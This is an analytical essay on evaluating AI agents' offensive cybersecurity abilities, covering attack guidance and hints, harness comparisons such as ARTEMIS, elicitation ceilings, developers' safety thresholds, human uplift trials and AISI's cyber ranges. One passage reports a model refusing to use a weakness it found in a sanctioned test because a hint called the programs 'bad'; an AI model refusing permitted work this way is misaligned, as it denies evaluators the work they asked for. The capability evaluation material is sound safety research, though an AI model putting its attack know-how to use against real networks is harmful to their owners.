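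The coding agent did help Sonnet prepare the necessary files in the first stage, raising the success rate from 62% to 79%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the operating system had to accept and run those files. Guidance for one stage may add little to the final result if the agent fails at the next.

These harnesses differed in tools and general organisation, not in their knowledge of attacks. Their near-equal scores show that extra structure does not automatically help, but good hints or a good attack plan could still help.

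### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

There are signs that stronger models gain less from guidance about how to organise an attack. The experts' tree added 58 points for Llama 3 8B, 56 for Gemini 1.5 and 3 for GPT-4. The recommendations in Intentest reduced the number of rounds the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro needed, but it solved no more challenges. More structure made GPT-5 more consistent on the 30 web challenges described earlier, but did not increase the number it could solve at least once.

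Hints followed a different pattern in the study by Probst and colleagues. Without the techniques, hints helped GPT-4o complete three more tasks and Llama 8B one more, but didn't help Qwen complete any more. The human tester in the earlier study completed two more with hints. A weak agent may be unable to use a hint, and a strong one may already know where to look, so hints may help agents of intermediate ability most.

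However, the human tester had little room to improve. The gains can also be compared by odds, the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones. Hints multiplied GPT-4o's odds by 2.8, from 5/7 to 8/4, and the human's by 3.7, from 9/3 to 11/1. There are too few tasks to tell from either measure who benefited more, but a shrinking gain in percentage points may only mean that the agent is close to solving every task.

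Guidance may still help a model with harder tasks when the model no longer needs it for easy ones. Intentest's recommendations saved no rounds on easy challenges, 3.6 on medium ones and 8.9 on hard ones. CheckMate's planner also improved on Claude Code, which had beaten the older structured systems.

None of these studies tested guidance on a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. They also used different tasks and kinds of guidance, so comparing an older model in one study with a newer model in another cannot isolate the effect of model progress. An evaluator would need to test several model generations with the same guidance, on tasks hard enough that the newest model does not solve them all.

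### Organisation or answers?

A small simulation shows why it matters whether guidance describes attacks in general or reveals details of the particular target. *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Zennaro and Erdődi, 2020) describes an agent facing a server with 64 ports, one of which leads to a vulnerable service. The vulnerable port changes every episode. The agent can scan the server to find the right port or attack any port directly.

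An agent that tries 64 equally likely ports one by one, without scanning, needs 32.5 attempts on average. It needs two steps if told to scan first and then attack the port it finds, and only one if told the port. The advice to scan provides almost all of the benefit even though it contains no information about this particular server, whereas the port number provides log₂(64) = 6 bits.

An agent can also learn the general strategy through practice. The agent in this simulation learned to scan first after about 200 episodes, averaged over 100 repetitions. Organisation therefore substitutes for experience, which may explain why it helps less when a model has already learned about penetration testing from its training data.

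The advice helps only if it fits the environment. In a second simulation with 16 ports, the defender could detect a scan and move the service. When detection was certain, the agent learned nothing from scanning and needed more than 16 steps on average, partly because its occasional scans kept causing the service to move. An agent with firm instructions to scan first would have done even worse.

Zennaro and Erdődi distinguish several ways to give a learning agent prior knowledge. The designer can create entries in the agent's table of values only for situations it meets, since most possible situations never occur. The designer can also treat situations as the same if they call for the same action, or have the agent learn from examples of successful attacks. The first two methods give the agent information about the form of the problem. Examples can do the same, but they can also contain answers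 if they come from targets too similar to the test targets.

Nakano and colleagues used the same experts' attack tree for every machine, so it mostly provided organisation. The hints from Probst and colleagues depended on the target, so they gave away part of the answer. A hint that singles out one of 12 equally likely kinds of weakness supplies about 3.6 bits of information. Probst and colleagues argue that scanning tools routinely provide such information. If so, the hints fairly represent what an attacker with those tools would have, but an agent that receives them still skips part of discovery.

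Their checklist was closer to pure organisation. It contained 47 commands for finding 12 kinds of weakness and was the same for every task. In the follow-up experiment with Llama 8B, where every agent also had hints, adding the checklist did not raise the number of solved tasks in any of 11 comparisons, and in five it lowered the number by one or two. The checklist may have helped slightly when combined with all four other techniques, since the agent solved eight tasks with the full set in the main experiment and seven without the checklist. A checklist of places to look probably helps little if the agent already knows where to look, so an experiment without hints would test it better.

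The expert's plan in the study by Mamun and colleagues revealed much more to the agent. For the harder scenario, it identified the kind of file that contained a password and the kind of shared folder that would lead to the most important server. Following such a plan shows that an agent can carry out an attack, but not that it can find one on its own.

Subtasks raise the same issue. As Mamun and colleagues explain, Cybench divides its challenges into subtasks so that evaluators can measure partial progress. If the agent sees these subtasks while it works, they can also act as hints. For example, the question "Which file contains the weakness?" reveals that the weakness is in a file. Evaluators can avoid this by using subtasks only for scoring, or they can report guided and unguided results separately.

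Guidance can also include answers by accident. Intentest's recommendations came from a library of earlier attacks, which could have included solutions to the test challenges. Wang and colleagues excluded material that mentioned the challenges, their competitions or known collections of solutions, then checked samples of what remained. They acknowledge that they could have missed a reworded solution.

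The model's training data could also affect the comparison. The CheckMate researchers avoided puzzles from Hack The Box, a popular training site, because many solutions are public. Nakano and colleagues took all ten of their machines from that site. If the model has memorized a solution, it may need no guidance, which would make the guidance look less useful than it is. Or a technique named in the tree might trigger a memorized solution that the model would not otherwise have produced. Either effect could occur even when both agents use the same model.

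### Controls for the content of guidance

To find out which part of the guidance matters, an evaluator can test several versions of it with the same model, harness and budget.

| Version | How to make it | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Leave the guidance out | Starting point |
| Placebo guidance | Write a plan of the same length and format with no useful content | Extra text and a more orderly prompt |
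| Wrong guidance | Use a plan or hint that does not fit the target | Whether the agent follows guidance without checking it |
| Facts without structure | Put the same facts in random order, without stages or links | Content without organisation |
| Full guidance | Use the original | The complete effect |

Suppose the success rates are 30% without guidance, 34% with the placebo, 18% with wrong guidance, 50% with the unstructured facts and 54% with full guidance. Full guidance then raises success by 20 points over the placebo. Most of that gain comes from the facts, because organising them adds only 4 points. Wrong guidance lowers success by 16 points compared with the placebo, which suggests that the agent often follows it even when evidence from the target contradicts it.

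A good placebo is difficult to write. Nonsense might confuse the agent and make the real guidance look better. General advice about careful work, such as reading each result before continuing, might itself help the agent. A plan for an unrelated office task could have the right length and format, but the agent might ignore it as irrelevant. The evaluator could try two placebos and check whether they give similar results.

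If the guidance adds model calls, the placebo should add them too. For example, a placebo for the separate analysis call in the study by Probst and colleagues could ask the model to restate the latest output without analysing it.

To create wrong guidance, the evaluator can swap hints between tasks. This keeps their style and length the same, but the hints no longer match the target. The swapped tasks should involve different kinds of weakness, since otherwise a hint might still be correct. Real hints can also mislead. In the study by Probst and colleagues, one hint mentioned a backup script, and every model searched for a file literally called "backup". In another task, Llama 8B found a weakness but refused to use it because the hint had described the programs involved as "bad".

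For an attack tree, the version without structure would list all 30 techniques and their descriptions but leave out the rules about which can follow which. Code should still record the completed tasks for both agents. Another useful baseline is a plan the model writes for itself before it starts. If this works as well as an expert's plan, the benefit comes from having a plan, and the expert's knowledge adds little.

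Ideally, the people who write the guidance have not seen the test tasks. They can write it from general sources, test it on separate practice targets and record a fixed version before the evaluators choose the final tasks. If they have seen the tasks, even a checklist that looks general may be tailored to the test, because they know which kinds of weakness to include.

Guidance written in advance will usually have gaps. The checklist from Probst and colleagues left out searching files for passwords, although several of their tasks depended on it. An evaluator who notices such a gap during the test should leave the checklist unchanged and report the result. An improved checklist should then be tested on new tasks, because it would contain part of the answer to the old ones.

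## Should a risk assessment use matched agents or the strongest one?

A matched comparison estimates what guidance adds to an agent, but a risk assessment usually has to establish what the most capable system within an attacker's reach can do. Attackers do not have to match budgets or use a plain harness, so evaluators have good reason to test the strongest agent they can build, although testing that agent alone cannot show why it succeeded.

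### An effect and a ceiling

Let *s*(*h*, *b*) be a model's success rate in harness *h* with budget *b*. The effect of guidance at a fixed budget is a difference:

effect = s(guided, b) − s(plain, b)

The ceiling is the highest success rate an attacker could get from the model:

ceiling = max s(h, b), over all harnesses and budgets within the attacker's reach

Evaluators call the work of getting the best performance out of a model elicitation. It includes improving prompts, adding tools and raising the budget. Suppose an evaluator tests two models and gets these success rates:

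| Setup | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, fixed budget | 20% | 55% |
| Same harness with guidance, same budget | 45% | 60% |
| Strongest harness found, large budget | 50% | 75% |

Guidance adds 25 points for the older model and 5 for the newer one, while the ceiling rises from at least 50% to at least 75%. Someone who saw only the two effects might think the danger was shrinking. If a safety rule required extra protection above 70%, only the last row would trigger it.

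The case for testing the strongest agent starts with the fact that attackers can choose any system that works, without knowing why it works. Improving an agent can also be cheap. Wei and colleagues made one much better with less than $36 of computing, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from using ten times as many tokens, which takes no special skill from the operator. Overestimates and underestimates also have different consequences. If evaluators overestimate a model, its developer may delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, but if they underestimate it, the developer may release a dangerous model with too little protection, and cannot recall it if the weights are public.

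The case for matched agents is that a record score is hard to act on. Restricting access to the model would reduce the danger if most of the 75% comes from the model, but would help much less if most of it comes from a harness that anyone can download and connect to another model. Record scores are also hard to compare over time, since this year's agent may beat last year's only because evaluators have become better at building harnesses. A company with 50 engineers will probably get a higher score from the same model than one with five.

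Evaluators can estimate both quantities in one project. The first two rows of the table need the same tasks and budget. For the third row, evaluators can try many harnesses on practice tasks, choose the best and test it on new tasks. They should also plot the best result against the effort they spent. If the last week of work still raised success by 10 points, the true ceiling is probably well above the measured one.

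How much elicitation an assessment needs depends on the result. If a model succeeds in a plain harness, that is enough to show it can do the task. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range, and no one needed to test them in a better harness to conclude that they were capable of it. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do the task, because it might have succeeded in a better harness.

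### The same model in different harnesses

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten security professionals look for weaknesses in a university's live computer network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and five of those sections could be reached only through the university's private connection. Every participant had an account with student permissions. The professionals received $2,000 each and could work actively for up to ten hours. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked.

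The researchers built their own harness, ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and starts sub-agents with instructions written for each task. A separate module checks whether their findings are relevant and reproducible. At the end of each session, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears its context and continues. According to Lin and colleagues, this design improves planning and organisation but does not add to the model's security knowledge.

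Each vulnerability earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

score = sum of (complexity + severity weight)

The severity weights were 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, from informative findings to critical ones. If the tester exploited the vulnerability, complexity was *D* + *E*, where *D* is the difficulty of finding it and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it. If the tester only confirmed that it existed, complexity was *D* − 0.2*E*. For a critical vulnerability with *D* = 5 and *E* = 5, exploiting it earns 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 points, and only confirming it earns 5 − 1 + 8 = 12.

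The best professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 when it used a mixture of models, ahead of the other nine professionals. The researchers also ran GPT-5 in ARTEMIS and in two existing harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the research agent CyAgent:

| Harness with GPT-5 | Time worked | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total score | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
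| ARTEMIS | 10 hours scored | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | Under 20 minutes | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | Just under 2 hours | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

The same model ranked below every professional in one harness and above half of them in another, where it scored 2.7 times as high. In a fourth harness, Incalmo, GPT-5 found nothing because a rigid task graph left it stuck in early discovery.

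Lin and colleagues attribute the differences between the three scores to the harnesses, but the agents also ran for very different lengths of time. An evaluator could separate the two factors by restarting Codex with notes from its earlier sessions until it too had worked for ten hours. This separation matters only for measuring the effect, not for estimating the ceiling, because an attacker who downloads ARTEMIS, which the researchers have released, gets both its organisation and its ability to run for long periods.

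The size of the gap also depends on what the evaluator values. ARTEMIS beat Codex by 14.6 points, with 11.6 from complexity and only 3 from severity. Lin and colleagues rewarded technically difficult work because they wanted to measure skill. Severity probably matters more in an assessment of possible damage, so the two harnesses would look almost equal there.

Chance could also explain some of the differences. The paper gives a single score for each pairing of model and harness, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. These percentages fit 18 and 17 out of 37 challenges, and the researchers attribute the difference to chance. They had not expected a large gain, since each challenge involves one machine and requires little long-term organisation. An evaluator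 who had compared the harnesses only on Cybench would have concluded that ARTEMIS was of no use and missed its possible value on a large network.

Switching the models inside ARTEMIS changed its score by 42 points, more than the difference between any two harnesses in the table. The stronger version used five models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. It cost $944 over its full 16 hours, against $291 for the GPT-5 version, so the two versions were not matched on cost either.

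ARTEMIS missed some of the vulnerabilities that the professionals found. To test whether it was capable of finding them, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each trial. It found the right vulnerability in eight of the 20 trials, and each of the four at least once. The researchers conclude that it had more trouble recognising promising places to attack than carrying out attacks. Each vulnerability had only one trial per hint level, and the results were erratic. For example, ARTEMIS found one vulnerability with a strong hint and with a weak one, but not with the hint in between.

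These trials would be unfair in a matched comparison, because the hints gave away part of the answer. They are relevant to the ceiling, since a human partner could give an agent similar hints. An agent could also help a human partner. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited a weakness on an old server that none of the professionals could, because their web browsers refused to open its login page. A team of people and agents might therefore do better than either alone, but the study did not include one.

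### Two errors from one weak baseline

A weak baseline makes guidance look more useful and the model look less dangerous. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts in a well-prepared plain harness and 50% with guidance. If the plain harness is badly prepared and loses commands or stops too soon, the baseline may drop to 15%. With the guided result still at 50%, the measured gain from guidance is then 35 points instead of 10. Anyone who uses the baseline to estimate the model's ability will also underestimate the model, which can reach at least 50%.

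ARTEMIS raised GPT-5's live-network score by 33.8 points over CyAgent and 14.6 points over Codex. A researcher who compared ARTEMIS only with CyAgent would therefore have reported more than twice the gain as one who compared it only with Codex. A risk assessor who ran only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse at this work than all ten professionals.

Readers can't easily tell from a published result whether the baseline was too weak or the harness understated what the model can do. Researchers have little reason to improve a baseline if that makes their new method less impressive, and developers who hope to release a model have little reason to look for a harness that makes it more dangerous. One remedy is for another team to spend as many hours on the baseline as the designers spent on the guided agent. The comparison still measures the effect of the guidance, and the better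 of the two agents gives a more realistic estimate of the model's maximum capability.

### What safety frameworks require

Developers' safety rules mostly concern the most that an attacker could do with a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators try to approximate this limit for the kind of attacker they have in mind, using the model's most capable settings and the best harnesses available at the time. If the company plans to release the weights, the tests should also allow for further training by attackers. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may find better methods after the release.

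A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first, described earlier, is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The second is to find previously unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it judged Astra by these two conditions. On September 1 it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

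OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. Experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to raise its privileges on a well-protected operating system.

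OpenAI banned expert guidance because the threshold is worded in terms of what a model can do without human help. But as the company points out, people who use agents for this kind of research normally direct them. The test therefore measured the strongest autonomous agent that OpenAI tried, and a skilled attacker working with Astra might achieve more. The lack of guidance would have mattered a great deal if Astra had failed, but Astra succeeded, and guidance could only have strengthened that conclusion.

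The same assessment compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's test of 22 software components similar to those that isolate its own systems, Astra broke through 10 and Sol broke through one. In Irregular's test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Such comparisons are good evidence of progress, but whether Astra meets the threshold depends on what it can do, and a large improvement over a weak model could still leave Astra below it.

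Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), but OpenAI's experts reported success against hardened software. Only OpenAI's tests had access to the public internet, and the targets also differed, so it is unclear whether stronger elicitation explains the discrepancy.

Other frameworks also call for strong elicitation. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to test models with suitable harnesses and other additions, so that the results cover the systems people are likely to build. Its cyber threshold concerns how much a model helps with high-impact attacks. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy accounted for the harnesses, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, but it set no formal threshold for cyber operations and named them only as a capability to investigate. Companies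 that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to matching the elicitation that relevant attackers could realistically achieve.

Evaluators do not always have time to look for ways to get more out of each model. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, it did not do this for the open models specifically, and it writes that its results probably underestimate them slightly. AISI estimated that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind, which it regards as time for defenders to prepare. Equal treatment made the comparison fair, but attackers can retrain an open model in ways that its developer cannot prevent. If retraining helps the open models more than better elicitation helps the closed ones, defenders have less time than AISI estimated.

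### People with and without AI

Some of the thresholds are themselves comparisons. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if AI makes possible some severe harm that people could not have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. To check this, evaluators need to know what people can do without the AI.

Researchers call the difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in human performance attributable to AI access, but avoids using the word as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. An uplift trial is also a matched comparison, but it compares people with and without AI access instead of agents with and without guidance. Because people differ so much in skill, researchers assign them to the two groups at random.

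The best trial so far in cybersecurity is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a study that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half could use AI models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

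The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, but the AI may still have had an effect. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 30% completed the chain without AI compared with 48% with it. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. The researchers would need about 115 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 18 points, and about 1,400 in each group for a difference of 5 points.

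Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. As with agents, comparing only successful attempts may understate the benefit, because the AI may have enabled some slower participants to finish.

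A measure of partial progress can detect smaller effects than a count of completed attacks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at simple attacks. Novices with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). This result is consistent with the early gains in the RAND trial, but a novice who gets one step further may still be far from completing an attack.

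A much larger data set comes from a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the 120 teams that used AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. With so many teams, the 27-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the report does not mention random assignment, and teams that know how to set up AI agents may also be better at hacking. The RAND trial is smaller and less precise, but its random assignment makes this bias much less likely.

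Trials with people take months, and the AI can change in the meantime. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the RAND challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. They also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target, so evaluators should reset every machine between runs.

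This test used the strongest system available and had no control group. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, from a chatbot that advises a person to an agent that acts on its own, so the test cannot show which change mattered more. The researchers also ran the agent themselves. A new trial could randomly assign novices to work without AI, with a chatbot, or with an agent. On the harder chains, the group without AI would probably fail almost every time, as the earlier one did. The uplift from the agent would then nearly equal the success rate of the novices who used it.

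## How far do test results carry over to real networks?

Most offensive-security agents attack networks built for the test, whereas ARTEMIS competed with professionals on a real university network. An evaluator can correctly measure the effect of guidance on a test network and still learn little about real attacks. How far the result carries over depends on what the test leaves out. The harm from real attacks also depends on how often attackers try and how much damage they do.

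### From simulator to live network

| Environment | What it adds | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | Very fast practice, with rules that set the result of each action | Real software and unexpected behaviour |
| Emulated network | Real operating systems on virtual machines, attacked with real tools | Size, users and defenders |
| Cyber range | The layout of a whole organisation, often with automated defences | People who use and guard the network |
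| Live network | Real users, staff and unplanned weaknesses | Repeatability, and the freedom to do damage |

More realistic tests take longer to run. In *PenGym*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed the same actions in the Network Attack Simulator and on virtual machines. Identifying a computer's operating system took 6 millionths of a second in the simulator and 3.6 seconds on a virtual machine. Raising privileges took 21 millionths of a second in the simulator, against 13 seconds on a virtual machine. Potteiger and colleagues trained each of their attackers for 1.25 million steps, which would take about two weeks at one second per step.

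Realism also makes it harder to test two agents under the same conditions. In a simulator, an evaluator can give both agents the same network and random events, and reset everything instantly. On a live network, users change their passwords and staff fix weaknesses, so the second agent attacks a slightly different network from the first. The evaluator also can't calculate what share of the weaknesses each agent found, because nobody has a complete list.

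### The same network with new addresses

Every computer on a network has an address, and organisations sometimes change these addresses. The change would hardly affect a human attacker, but an agent that has memorised which address to attack will fail.

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* reports a test of this from March 2026. The test simulated a small company network in NetSecGame, with five office computers and five servers. The agent started on a random office computer. It had to reach the servers, find the one with certain data, take control of it and copy the data to a machine on the internet within 100 steps. The researchers made six versions of the network that differed only in their addresses. They trained the learning agents on five versions and tested every agent on the sixth.

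| Agent | Success on familiar addresses | Success on new addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of valid actions | – | 6% |
| Deep Q-learning | 25% | 2% |
| Deep Q-learning with an extra memory of successes | 35% | 2–3% |
| Deep Q-learning from text | 100% or 0% | 0% |
| Q-learning with roles instead of addresses | 95% in four of five training runs | 66% |
| MAML, which practises on the new network first | 35–42% at the end of training | 40% |
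| Reptile, a simpler version of MAML | Unstable | 3% |
| Language model with small trained models to choose actions | 52% | 52% |
| Language model with prompts only | No training | 95% |

The agent that learned from text is the most extreme case, but the paper's accounts of it conflict. It won every game on familiar addresses according to the results, but none according to a later analysis of its behaviour. Either everything it had learned became useless on new addresses, or it had never learned the task. The researchers found a plausible reason for it to fail. A language model converted each observation into numbers, and situations that differed only in their addresses got very different numbers.

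The two ordinary deep Q-learning agents lost 28 percentage points on average, which is harder to explain because their input contained no addresses. The drop could come from their training, since they trained on one version of the network for the familiar test but moved through five in turn for the new test. The paper also describes the simpler agent as similarly successful on new and familiar addresses after training on all five versions, which supports this explanation.

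Another agent replaced addresses with roles, such as "a controlled computer with remote login". It transferred far better but still lost about 30 points. When several computers fit the same description, the agent picks one, typically at random, which may account for part of the loss.

The role descriptions are a form of structured guidance because experts decided which features of a computer matter. But this agent also had its own reward scheme and rules that removed pointless actions, and it trained for 331,000 episodes, while the ordinary deep Q-learning agents trained for 5,000. To measure what the roles contributed, the researchers would have needed to compare this agent with one that had the same learner, rewards, rules and amount of training but used addresses instead of roles.

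The language model with prompts won 250 of 263 games, in about 28 steps per win. It had never trained on any of the six networks, so the sixth was no newer to it than the others, and there is no drop in performance from familiar to new networks to measure. Its original training had given it general knowledge of computer attacks, which the other learners had to discover by trial and error. MAML had a different advantage, since it could play 150 practice games on the new network before the scored games began. The researchers point out these differences and advise against crediting any single component. Their table can help readers choose an agent for a given situation, but it can't show which learning method transfers best from an equal start.

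The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' reward-machine agents. Stage tracking might still work if the machines' addresses changed, because the stages of an attack do not depend on addresses, but the neural network for each stage could have memorised particular machines.

### Real actions or simulated ones?

PenGym rebuilds networks from the Network Attack Simulator with virtual machines and converts each simulated action into a real one. Nguyen and colleagues trained five agents in the simulator and five in PenGym for 100 episodes each, then tested both groups in both environments. The network had three computers, and the shortest attack took six steps. Every agent reached the goal in every test. The table shows the average number of steps.

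| Trained in | Tested in the simulator | Tested in PenGym |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 12.42 | 11.95 |
| PenGym | 7.99 | 7.72 |

Agents trained on real actions needed an average of 7.72 steps, while agents trained in simulation needed 11.95. The second group was slower even in the simulator where it had trained. Moving either group to the other environment changed its average by less than half a step. The skills carried over almost perfectly, and the groups differed because the agents trained on real actions had learned better.

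Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The more convincing one is that one of the five simulator agents trained badly. If the other four took 7.72 steps each, like the PenGym agents, the fifth must have taken about 29 to produce an average of 11.95, so the whole difference could come from one unlucky training run. They also suggest that simulated actions can fail at random, which may confuse an agent. But they set the main attack in this experiment to succeed 99.9999% of the time, so an agent could have tried it 10,000 times with only a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

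Nguyen and colleagues also trained one agent per environment on each of five networks, including the original one, and recorded the number of steps in the last training episode. The PenGym agent took fewer steps on two networks and more on three, so real actions gave no consistent advantage.

The transfer was also easy because Nguyen and colleagues built the real network from the simulator's own description, with the same computers, connections and weaknesses. To save time, PenGym stored the result of each action after its first success and reused it, which meant that much of the training on "real actions" consisted of looking up earlier results. The experiment shows that a simulator can stand in for a small network built to match it, but most real networks have no simulator description.

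### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's ranges are closer to a company's network. The Last Ones, a 32-step range, was a small, weakly defended network with a way in deliberately built into it. No model completed it until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, and did so in three of ten attempts. The same article reports three successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while gentic.news reports two, a difference that hardly matters with so few attempts.

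AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the US security company SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agents started on an attacker's machine with no login details for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research section. AISI had not planted a way in, so to succeed, an agent had to find one the designers had not intended.

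On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it the first time the institute used it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, something AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Some articles compare those five hours with the five months of human work, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to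 build one.

### Zero Energy as a matched comparison

The three models had the same network and goal, so the test compares the models. The number of runs is small but sufficient for the main result. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, three equally capable models would be very unlikely to produce results that split so clearly by model. If only Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are compared, and they are equally capable, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

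The runs are less informative about each model's exact success rate. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true rate as low as 78%, and eleven in eleven with a rate as low as 76%. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, so leaving it out is reasonable.

The budget matters more for Sol than for the other two. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, far more than many evaluations allow. With a 15-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in about half its runs and GPT-6 Astra in no more than half. A stricter limit could have made either look as incapable as Sol.

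Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so success rates can't show any further improvement, but time and cost can. The newer model took about 36% as long as the older one and cost about 39% as much. Because none of these runs failed, the savings can't come from giving up early, which is a common problem with average step counts.

A setup error in the range's router complicates the result. It let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over a machine at the edge of the network. They still had no login details, but AISI describes this access as equivalent to starting with a foothold inside. The error was in the range itself, so all three models presumably had the same opportunity, but each had to discover and use it. If Sol overlooked it, Sol faced a longer attack than the Astra models did. The comparison would still be fair, because noticing such an opening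 is part of the skill under test.

The error further weakens claims about absolute skill, because the test no longer shows whether Astra could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which would divide the attack into breaking in and moving around inside the network.

The test also doesn't measure the effect of guidance, since no model received any. Adding a planner to either Astra model could not raise its success rate on this range, although it might reduce the time and cost. Sol would be the better model for testing guidance. If Sol succeeded with a planner or a different prompt and the same budget, the gap between Sol and Astra would partly reflect how well each model organises an attack without help.

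### Defenders, safeguards and internet access

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders. An agent could attack conspicuously for 40 hours without anyone intervening. On a monitored network, someone might disconnect the machine under attack after a single alarm.

Tests of individual skills suggest that this omission is important. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on small tasks. Success at finding and using software weaknesses rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, and success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. Success at evasion, or avoiding detection, barely changed, from 51% to 52%. On Zero Energy, where evasion mattered little, Sol had no successes and Astra had eleven out of eleven. A range with active defenders might show a much smaller improvement.

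AISI lists other ways the range differed from a typical company's network. It turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. That could make an attack easier or harder, since a larger network has more ways in but takes longer to explore. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human partner might improve it.

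Failing on the range does not prove that a model is safe either. Sol could not complete an attack on Zero Energy, but according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it found several previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software and mobile devices, some with a potentially large impact. An attacker could have used one of those weaknesses without Sol's help.

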